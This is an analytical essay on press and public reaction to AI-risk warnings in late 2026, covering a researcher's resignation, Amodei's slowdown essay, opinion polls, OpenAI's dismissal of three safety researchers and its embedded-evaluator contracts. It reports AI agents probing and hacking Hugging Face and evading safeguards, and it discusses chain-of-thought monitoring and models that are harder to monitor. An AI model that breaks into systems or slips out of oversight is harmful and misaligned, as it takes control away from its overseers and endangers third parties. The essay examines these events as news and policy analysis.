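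### From a resignation to a joint call

On the evening of 8 September, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Hopkins (2026) reports in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Wall Street Journal reported the story within hours.

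Press coverage soon muddled some details. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, had a headline about what Coxon saw in three years "at the lab". Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, wrote that he had spent four months at Anthropic. Both figures can be right if he spent most of the three years at OpenAI, but then the headline greatly overstated how long he had worked at Anthropic. Fortune also reported that 100 million people had seen his posts, whereas Hopkins gives 104 million views, which can include several by the same person.

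*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Readers probably learned more from his reply than from the resignation, because producing that plan was partly his job.

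On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes his main argument, that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He also wanted independent auditors to check companies' safety standards, and global cooperation on rules. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on social media the same day. Musk's whole response was "Dario is right", according to Brewster's (2026) *'Dario is right'*. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

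Reporters had more detail to cover than in May 2023, when many of the same people signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. Amodei's essay gave a cause and a remedy, which the 2023 statement did not.

### Headlines about who had spoken

The headlines were mostly about the speakers. Isaac's report had "Top A.I. Leaders" in its headline, as did *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* in The American Conservative (Day, 2026). Public radio ran *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown* (Bond, Neely and Nadworny, 2026), and the newsletter Tangle ran *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026). In these four headlines and those of The Times of Israel, Yahoo News, Axios and The Irish Times, the subject was company leaders who wanted a slowdown. None of the eight mentioned auditors or any incident involving an AI system.

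The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026) left Amodei, who had made the call, out of its headline and introduced him underneath as Anthropic's founder and chief executive. Editors may have judged that readers would recognise Musk but not Amodei. Naming Musk is a sensible way to attract readers, but it gives him more prominence than Amodei when he contributed three words.

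Headlines about public appeals normally name the people who made them, so these eight are weak evidence of a fixation on personality, and they are not a representative sample. The summaries beneath the headlines often explained more. The summary for *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) included Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Bond and colleagues' summary mentioned fears that the industry was racing to build technology people could not control, which combines a structural explanation (the race) with a technical one (the lack of control).

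News about institutions also appeared that week. By 16 September, The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, had carried stories about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google setting up a standards body and about how OpenAI's agents had behaved before a major hack. Nobody seems to have counted such stories, so it is unknown whether they became more or less common after Amodei's essay.

### The events behind the warnings

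The warnings drew on several developments that call for different remedies. One involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision and can work together in swarms. By mid-September, reporters were reporting that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before attacking it in July. Amodei's six-month forecast describes this kind of incident across the whole internet.

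To judge the forecast, readers would need to know whether agents can break into computers without human help, copy themselves onto them, and keep running after their developer tries to shut them down. The Hugging Face attack is evidence mainly on the first point. Berkowitz's summary line gave the outcome and the date but none of the steps in between, so readers who stopped there had only a frightening prediction and Amodei's name.

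Brewster connected the leaders' statements to Anthropic's revelation days earlier that people were using its chatbot, Claude, to try to create bioweapons, spy on Ukraine and cheat users of dating apps. In these cases the danger comes from the user's intentions, and the system does roughly what the user wants. Companies can respond by checking their customers more closely or making the model refuse more requests, but these measures do little about an agent that breaks out of a test by itself.

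Coxon's main concern was self-improvement, the prospect that AI systems will design better AI systems, which I. J. Good described in 1965. This was a direction of research rather than an incident, and outsiders had little way to check how much progress the companies had made.

A slowdown would help with some of these dangers more than others. It is most relevant to self-improvement, and it would give engineers time to contain agents better. But a fraudster on a dating app can keep using a model that is already on sale. Readers who learned only that the leaders wanted to slow down could not tell which dangers a slowdown would reduce.

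### Critics from the left and the right

Commentators attacked the coverage from several political directions. Natasha Lennard argued in The Intercept that the warnings hid known harms. Journalism writer Jeff Jarvis complained that the press treats company heads as intellectuals. NewsBusters, a conservative site that looks for liberal bias in the American media, objected that the coverage served regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

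The technology journalist Karl Bode wrote on 14 September that the press had spent a week in a "hysterical froth" over claims by people without the experience or credentials to make them. He saw no evidence that software was about to gain human awareness and kill everyone. He argued that the obsession with doomsday hid a deadlier problem, which was that the regulators who are supposed to protect the public no longer function. Words such as "corruption" and "deregulation", he wrote, were "conspicuously absent" from the reporting. He thought that owners had gutted American news companies, which could not explain what automation does in a country that corporations run.

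Bode expected criminals to use AI agents to create new bioweapons or attack the power grid. He accepted that the speed and scale of automated hacking were new and that the alarm about them was largely genuine. He also worried about companies that use automation to deny people health care or weaken organised labour.

Part of Bode's argument fails because the usual case for existential risk, such as Nick Bostrom's, does not require a machine to be aware of anything, and Coxon's post referred to superintelligence, which is a level of ability. Bode is also too quick to dismiss the researchers' credentials. Musk and Hawking were outsiders when they gave their warnings in 2014, but Coxon had helped to build the models and Hubinger led research on controlling them. Neither job makes a person an authority on regulators, though, and Bode may well know more about them.

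Bode's complaint about missing words is a claim about textual displacement. A researcher could test it by comparing how often those words appeared in that week's articles and in an ordinary week's, but Bode gives no count. His own article also relies a good deal on character to explain events. He describes the researchers as overpaid young men who got spooked, describes Altman and Musk in much harsher terms, and says the real problem with AI is bad and ignorant people. A reader could finish the article with a strong opinion of these individuals but only a general idea of which regulator had failed to do what.

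Lennard's objection resembles the one that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Their experiments are evidence against it if she means that readers forget the known harms, but not if she means that editors have less room to cover them.

Jarvis's complaint fits the way newspapers handled Amodei's essay. The same 3,800-word argument from a professor would hardly have led the news. Editors had good reason to treat Amodei differently, since he runs one of the companies he was writing about and can slow it down himself. But that is a reason to treat the essay as a company announcement and ask what Anthropic would do, by when, and who would check.

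The regulatory capture that NewsBusters fears could happen through Amodei's auditors. An audit may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so requiring audits can protect the firms that are already ahead. Whether it does depends on who writes the standards, who pays the auditors and whether small developers are exempt. A news report on these details would help both readers who fear capture and those who want stricter rules, and would need very little about Amodei's personality.

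### Why a leader's motives may not matter

An obvious reply to the critics is that a company head's warning against his own product is news, because people usually praise what they sell. This warning also came from rivals who seldom agree and who had the power to act on it. An editor who played down the story because Amodei might be insincere would have kept readers from learning that the heads of the leading companies thought the pace of AI development was unsafe.

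Whether a danger is real also does not depend on the motives of the person who points it out. If agents can break into other companies' systems, they can do so even if critics are right that Amodei mentioned it to make his models sound powerful.

This reply is weaker when readers have only the speaker's word. Nobody outside Anthropic could easily check what its unreleased models could do, so readers of the six-month forecast had to decide how far to trust the forecaster, and his motives were relevant to that. Motives matter less when a report includes the evidence and reasoning. When reports leave these out, readers are more likely to argue about sincerity, even if the reporter has no interest in personalities.

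*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports on a Politico poll taken just after the essay. About half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity believe their own warnings, and 26 per cent said the warnings were marketing.

### What the polls found

The London firm Public First conducted the Politico poll online. Asked to rate the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 17 per cent of people called it "almost certain", 20 per cent "significant" and 26 per cent "moderate". News reports rounded the total of 63 per cent up to about two-thirds. Landymore (2026) overstated the result much more, under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Fewer than four in ten chose either of the top two answers, and someone who calls a risk moderate is not necessarily terrified. The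 word "now" also implies a change, which a single poll cannot show.

Later polls asked different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. YouGov, polling for The Economist, asked how serious the risks were (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of development, and Labow reports the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll asked about survival, trust and rules in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September.

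| Poll | Dates | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans | People wanted to slow development but not stop it |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | Americans | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious |
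| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

Answers about slowing down depended heavily on the options offered. Politico asked people to choose between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing, for the sake of the benefits. Forty-eight per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options. Forty-seven per cent chose slowing down, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some of Politico's 48 per cent would probably have chosen a slowdown if they had been given that option.

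Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents harming it, and 52 per cent chose humans while 33 per cent chose agents. The poll followed weeks of warnings about rogue agents, so the public had not simply adopted the fear the news emphasised. Anthropic's revelations about the misuse of Claude may have contributed to the result, but people already had good reasons to fear other people long before September.

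Republicans and Democrats differed on the danger of AI more than some reports suggested. Landymore saw only slight variation in the Politico poll, where 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. But in the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The parties were closer on remedies. About eight in ten adults overall, with similar shares in both parties, said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

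In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked on 10 September whether human extinction from AI was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. The wording does not measure how likely people think extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent could reasonably call it realistic. On 25 September, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked about companies' ability to control their models and prevent their use for stealing confidential data, which frames the danger as a matter of competence.

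YouGov summed up the mood in the title *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. In early October, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies. Yet half of them still used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. These polls concerned companies and the technology, so they do not show how Britons felt about Amodei or Altman.

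### Quinnipiac in March and September

Quinnipiac had asked Americans about AI in the spring as well, which makes its polls the natural place to look for a change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March, covered 1,397 adults interviewed by telephone from 19 to 23 March. Many of the questions in the two polls sound alike, but only one of these pairs matches:

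| Subject | March | September | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 55% expected more harm than good, 34% more good than harm | 53% more harm, 34% more good | Yes |
| Concern | 80% very or somewhat concerned about AI | 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | No |
| Trust | 21% trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time | 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies | No |
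| Rules | 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI | 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies | No |
| Pace | 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected | 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down | No |

The seven-point drop between March and September in the second row may reflect the change in question rather than a fall in concern. In March people could be concerned about anything from lost jobs to fake videos, while the September question covered only survival. The share who were "very concerned" was 38 per cent in both polls, which is more striking because the September question described a much more extreme outcome. We can't know how people would have answered that question in March.

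On the matching question, the share expecting more harm than good fell by two points. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. For the difference between two independent polls, the margins combine as follows:

margin for the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

If the September poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the change is 4.7 points, so the true change probably lay between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The September warnings did not produce a large jump in the share of people who expected more harm than good. That share had jumped earlier, from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026.

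The question may be a poor measure of concern about the dangers the leaders warned of. It is about people's day-to-day lives, and someone can come to fear extinction in ten years without expecting AI to make next week any worse. People who already expected more harm than good also had no way to report that they now expected much more harm.

### Why before and after is not enough

Even a perfectly matched question could not isolate the effect of the coverage, because a change between two polls combines several things:

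change = effect of coverage of leaders + effect of the events themselves + effect of everything else that happened + sampling error

Between March and September, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, more people used AI at work, and data centres became an issue in the midterm election campaign. These developments could have changed opinion even if Amodei had written nothing. Other developments could also have hidden an effect of the warnings. If the warnings raised pessimism by five points and a useful new product lowered it by seven, the two polls would still have produced the results they did.

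Some of the people who answered the AP-NORC poll from 24 to 28 September had probably heard of the training pause that OpenAI began on 20 September. Politico's poll was earlier, so its respondents could not have heard of the pause.

Separating the leaders' effect on public opinion from that of the events is even harder. People who read that Amodei feared agent swarms learned about the agents and about Amodei at the same time. A poll might have shown that they were more worried, but not whether an article about the same agents would have worried them as much without mentioning a famous person.

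A shorter interval between polls would rule out some of the competing explanations. YouGov asked its British question on 10 September, two days after Coxon's post and two days before Amodei's essay. It could have repeated the question on 14 September to measure the change over the weekend when the leaders spoke. Fewer other events would have affected the answers in four days, though some people would still have been learning about Coxon's post.

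Older polls also show that the public wanted a slower pace long before the leaders called for one. In May 2025, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77 per cent of Americans wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid mistakes at the outset, even if breakthroughs came later as a result. A year later, 71 per cent said AI was moving too fast in a poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. The leaders were therefore partly catching up with the public on pace. AP-NORC's figure of 64 per cent in September came from a different organisation and a different sample, so it does not mean that the leaders' support made the idea less popular.

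Averages can also hide changes within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings from company leaders, so the warnings alone don't explain the difference well. Conservatives may have followed Trump, who dismissed the danger, or liberals may have come to distrust an industry that had grown close to him. If conservatives had simply followed famous names, Musk's support for a slowdown should have made them more worried, though it came too late to have had much effect.

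### Distrusted leaders and popular remedies

Only 3 per cent of the people in Quinnipiac's September poll had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 21 per cent had some. Forty-five per cent had none at all and 29 per cent not much, which makes 74 per cent with little or no trust. In the same poll, 91 per cent thought it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Many people must have given both answers. If 74 per cent distrust the leaders and 86 per cent want standards, the smallest possible overlap is:

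74 + 86 − 100 = 60 per cent

By the same reasoning, at least 47 per cent were concerned about human survival and also distrusted the people warning them about it. People also supported an institutional remedy even though company heads had led the news.

This conflicts with a strong version of audience displacement, in which stories about leaders teach people that AI risk is a matter of good and bad men. People who had learned that would be expected to ask for better men, or to lose interest once they decided the men were dishonest. Few Americans seem to have done either.

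However, support for a remedy does not show what people think caused the problem. People who believe that Altman is a liar have good reason to want independent standards, as do people who believe that competition would make any chief executive cut corners. Both groups count towards the 86 per cent, because Quinnipiac, unlike Iyengar, did not ask who or what had caused the problem. The poll is therefore compatible with an audience that explains AI risk entirely through the personalities of company leaders and wants the law to restrain those leaders.

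People may also agree with standards simply because a pollster proposes them. "Independent safety standards" sound sensible, and it takes some confidence to oppose them over the telephone. In Quinnipiac's poll, 95 per cent of respondents took a side. Verasight asked who should decide whether a model was safe and let people answer that they did not know enough to judge, which more than half did.

Two results suggest that the support is more than politeness. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development as a drawback, and only 9 per cent objected. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a June survey of American voters, found that people chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. Making people choose between policies is a better test than asking whether they support one, because they cannot agree with everything. The institute campaigns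 for such standards and wrote the options, so the result shows a stable preference among those options, but not that people would have thought of standards themselves.

Support can also be wide without being strong. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, so only about 2 per cent both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. About one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction therefore ranked AI that high, hardly more than the one in seventeen among all voters. Voters who agree in September that companies should meet standards may likewise choose a candidate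 for other reasons.

The word "independent" could also be misunderstood. In the week of Amodei's essay, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body of their own. Some of the 86 per cent might have welcomed it, and others might have seen it as what they wanted to avoid. People seem to agree that somebody other than the companies should set the rules, but not on who that should be. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of it.

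Answers people give in their own words are better evidence of how they explain the problem than answers they pick from a list. The Associated Press interviewed some Americans for its report on the poll, published by Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, gave institutional and structural explanations. She said the government was letting companies do whatever they wanted, and she rejected the argument that America must do something because China does it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, feared for his job and drew his picture of a machine uprising from the *Terminator* films. He did not know where AI would end up and saw nothing he could do to control it. Neither mentioned Amodei, Altman or Musk in the remarks the agency printed.

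Reporters choose whom to interview and what to quote, so two people prove little. A pollster could ask two thousand people the same question. Before mentioning standards, the interviewer would ask why a company might release a system that its own staff considered dangerous, and write down the answer. If many people spoke of one man's vanity or ambition and then supported independent standards, this would be a sign of audience displacement that none of the September polls could have detected. If most spoke of competition, profit or weak laws, it would be hard to argue that the headlines had taught them to blame individuals.

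## Why reporters write about people, and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Elon Musk got into the headlines about Dario Amodei's September essay with a three-word comment. Checking Amodei's forecast about swarms of AI agents would have taken a reporter weeks and required help from companies that seldom let outsiders see their systems. This difference in effort probably explains much of the attention that AI news gives to leaders. The companies' secrecy and the leaders' own ways of reaching an audience add to that attention.

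### What a statement costs

The easiest AI story to write repeats a chief executive's words. In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, Bode defines this type as reporting that passes on an executive's claims without context, correction or challenge. His examples are mostly headlines, such as one in Fortune about Sam Altman calling Gen Z the luckiest kids in history and another about Musk predicting robot surgeons in three years. Under his mock rules for such stories, the reporter must never dispute the claim, mention the executive's earlier false promises, quote an independent expert, or check later whether the claim came true.

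Following any of these rules saves time. Bode notes that calling an expert can delay publication and reduce the outlet's advertising traffic. Repeating an executive's statement is also safe, even if the statement is foolish, because the executive did make it.

Bode doubts that many people read these stories, and thinks outlets produce them to please advertisers, event sponsors and sources. Editors might reply that readers like famous names. Bode picked the headlines himself, so they don't show how common the practice is, and headlines alone don't show whether the articles challenged the claims. He also has no readership figures, though outlets could check their own traffic data. An outlet that dropped these stories would lose visitors if readers want them, or sponsors and interviews if Bode is right.

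### What reporters cannot see

In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), they wrote that AI companies know much about the limits of their systems and safeguards that the public does not, and have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. They added that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements limited what they could say. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against staff who published risk-related information after other processes had failed.

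These conditions lead reporters to write about people. Outsiders can see that an employee has resigned or signed a letter, but they can't see the fault inside the company that worried the employee. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. If confidentiality agreements kept the signatories from giving details, reporters could report little except who they were and how worried they felt.

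Members of Congress have trouble getting details too. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked the company for the logs. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released them and had instead pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside assessments. One of the assessors was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and companies can also restrict what it publishes. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a non-disclosure agreement, and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for the published summary.

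Secrecy also makes technical reporting risky. In early September, reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately limited people's view of the reasoning of its newest model, Astra, to make the model more capable. OpenAI did not confirm this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting" towards models that nobody could monitor (TNW, 2026). If the reporting was confused, OpenAI could have cleared it up by publishing more about the model. A reporter who writes that somebody has resigned is much less likely to be rebuked in this way.

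### The industry's own shows

Company leaders and investors can now reach large audiences without going through reporters. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* describes a group of podcasts made by and for AI insiders. Four venture capitalists host *All-In*, and *The a16z Show* belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has committed billions of dollars to AI startups. OpenAI bought *TBPN* in the spring of 2026 for more than $100 million. An executive who can talk to friendly hosts has less reason to answer a sceptical reporter, who may then have to quote the podcast.

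The focus on personality extends to podcasts. Three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *All-In* released an episode titled "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" One host, David Sacks, reasonably asked what new evidence Coxon had brought. Another, Jason Calacanis, asked whether Coxon was a "rogue agent", and the hosts went on to discuss whether he was part of a plot to turn the public against AI. They were explaining his warning about the technology by speculating about his motives.

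Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, devoted a podcast monologue to the technical details of the Hugging Face attack, including how the agents had turned an internal system into a message board. He compared this to Philip II of Macedon assembling the army that his son Alexander would lead into Persia. Patel's YouTube channel has more than 1.4 million subscribers, so long technical explanations can find an audience. But according to Columbia Journalism Review, he was less interested in the legal questions and the public's alarm. Coverage that focuses on technical details instead of chief executives can also leave less room for explaining institutions.

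### Reasons to write about people

Where no law sets a rule, a company leader's decision often serves as one. On 12 September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get ongoing access to OpenAI similar to that of employees. He was not obliged to promise this, and a different chief executive might not have, so any explanation of what happened to outside evaluation afterwards should include him. Casar addressed his complaint about the missing logs to Altman personally, presumably because Altman could order their release.

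Writing about people also gives readers a reason to keep reading. A reader who wants to know why a company dismissed someone may read three paragraphs on auditing that they would otherwise skip. The results of Kimberly Gross's experiment on prison sentences concern participants' feelings and opinions, so they do not settle whether such readers learn more.

Personal stories can also mislead readers about how common a problem is. In experiments that Dolf Zillmann and Hans-Bernd Brosius reviewed in *Exemplification in Communication* (2000), readers tended to judge how common a problem was from the individual cases used to illustrate it, even when the article also gave accurate figures. Someone who reads about three dismissals at one company could easily conclude that the company habitually dismisses its critics, which three cases cannot establish.

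None of this requires the person to be famous. Most readers had never heard of the three researchers who lost their jobs at OpenAI in October 2026, but two of them, unlike Altman, worked with the company's outside evaluators.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. The three published a letter on 8 October, and OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals the next day.

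OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In its statement of 9 October, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), it said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the three had disclosed. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported that the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. The company did not specify the violations or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

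Korbak did connect them. He said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The company's head of safety said they no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter of 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that an executive had given Wang access to his or her email for recruiting. When Wang no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They said Balesni had shared materials with people at other companies after removing sensitive details and checking with his managers. All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about Astra's supposed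 new design.

Both accounts may be partly true. Korbak could have been doing his job in good faith and still have passed on something that OpenAI wanted to keep inside the company. This might have happened because, as Korbak and colleagues wrote in the letter, the investigation had no precedent and "internal policies were being developed in real time". OpenAI has an interest in appearing to punish carelessness rather than dissent, and the researchers have their reputations to protect. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

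### Why contact with METR mattered

The independence of an outside evaluation depends partly on what the company's employees may tell the evaluator. METR could not reconstruct an attack by OpenAI's agents without OpenAI's records, and it needed someone to tell it which records existed and what they meant. If employees may repeat only what the company's lawyers have approved, the evaluator gets the company's version of events, but employees who may say anything could reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that a hacker could use.

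The problem is greater when outsiders review OpenAI's methods and results than when they test a model themselves, because reviewers can only study what the company gives them. OpenAI has explained that it sometimes asks for such a review instead of having the tests repeated, because the tests take a lot of resources.

Balesni's part of the dispute concerned a technical problem. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and companies use software to check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. If a model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers that never become text, the software has less to read. In a July 2025 paper, around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had started the paper before joining OpenAI.

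By September 2026, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had also raised this issue, asking OpenAI in a letter what it had done to find out whether technical changes to Astra would affect oversight of its agents. The letter also asked why, only weeks after OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and hacked other firms, the company had released a model that it acknowledged was harder to monitor.

A company that gives up a more capable but less readable design may lose ground to one that adopts it. Balesni worked with other companies because of this competitive pressure, which anyone in his job would have faced. It is also why he had to discuss OpenAI's plans with people at competing firms, which most employers would forbid.

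### How much the reports explained

Reporters had little information at first. Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), for Fox Business, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* both led with the accusation. Sinkewicz's story also carried a picture of Altman from his trial against Musk. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) pointed out that TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt had all relied on the Journal's story. For a week, people could only guess whether the dismissals were connected to independent evaluation, because nobody had identified the outside organisation and the researchers had not yet spoken.

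The letter gave reporters the missing half. They made different use of it:

| Source | About the people | About outside evaluation and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| BNN Bloomberg, from the agency AFP | The accusation, OpenAI's denial and its praise for the three | The researchers' plea for permanent auditors inside OpenAI, and OpenAI's reply that it was finalising contracts with assessors |
| ABC News, from the Associated Press | Both sides' statements, with Korbak's and Balesni's explanations | A phrase on what METR is, and a mention of its August report |
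| Forlini, in Fortune | Each person's role and explanation, with the badge and the security guard | Korbak's role as METR's contact, and the fear that OpenAI would now give auditors less access |
| The researchers' letter | Their careers and a defence of each | Rules written during the investigation, and a request for clear ones |

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) is a fair and careful account of who said what. It identifies METR as an independent nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but does not explain what METR was allowed to see, who could approve its findings for publication, or what an employee could tell it. Without these details, Korbak's remark that talking to METR was his job sounds like a complaint about an unreasonable boss.

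Forlini explained more, although her article is the most personal of the three news reports. She had to mention Korbak's role in METR's audit to describe his dismissal properly, and she could then easily move on to the researchers' fear that OpenAI would restrict auditors. The scene with the security guard did not obscure this explanation, and it may have kept some people reading.

The headlines were less reliable. According to the one on AFP's report, the researchers said OpenAI fired them "over safety warnings", which suggests that they had publicly raised an alarm, as Coxon did. Balesni came closest to saying this when he wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests, but the letter is mostly about working with outsiders under unclear rules. Fortune's headline described the three as "involved in the Hugging Face hack investigation", though by Forlini's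 own account only two of them were. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* was closer to the known facts.

The three personal stories differ in how much readers can learn from them. Wang's is the easiest to follow, because clicking on the wrong email is a familiar mistake, but readers learn from it only that OpenAI's IT department was slow to remove access. They would learn the most about competition from Balesni's, once the reporter had explained how software reads a model's reasoning. Korbak's is probably the most useful for a short article, because his job was part of the procedure that readers need to understand, and the accusation against him was about how he did that job. To explain the accusation, a reporter has to say what the rule was, who wrote it and who could change it, or acknowledge that OpenAI would not disclose this.

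The same approach would work for a leader. An article on Altman's attitude to outside evaluators could compare his promise with the contracts OpenAI later signed.

### From the promise to the contracts

OpenAI announced those contracts on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR was to look for bad behaviour that OpenAI might have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its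 work with METR had therefore not come true.

Some of the terms cover the kind of conversation that Korbak said he was dismissed for. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

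Readers can use these terms to judge the reports when they appear. A report with many refused confirmations would mean something different from one with none. The terms also leave OpenAI with a good deal of control, since the company would have a reason to stress the confidentiality of any evidence that is also embarrassing.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it. But he concluded that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised on 12 September, and noted that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention that promise. He broke the last of Bode's mock rules by checking whether a chief executive's statement had come true. Altman's post was easy to report in September, and by November anyone could use it to judge the company.

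### Advice with some evidence behind it

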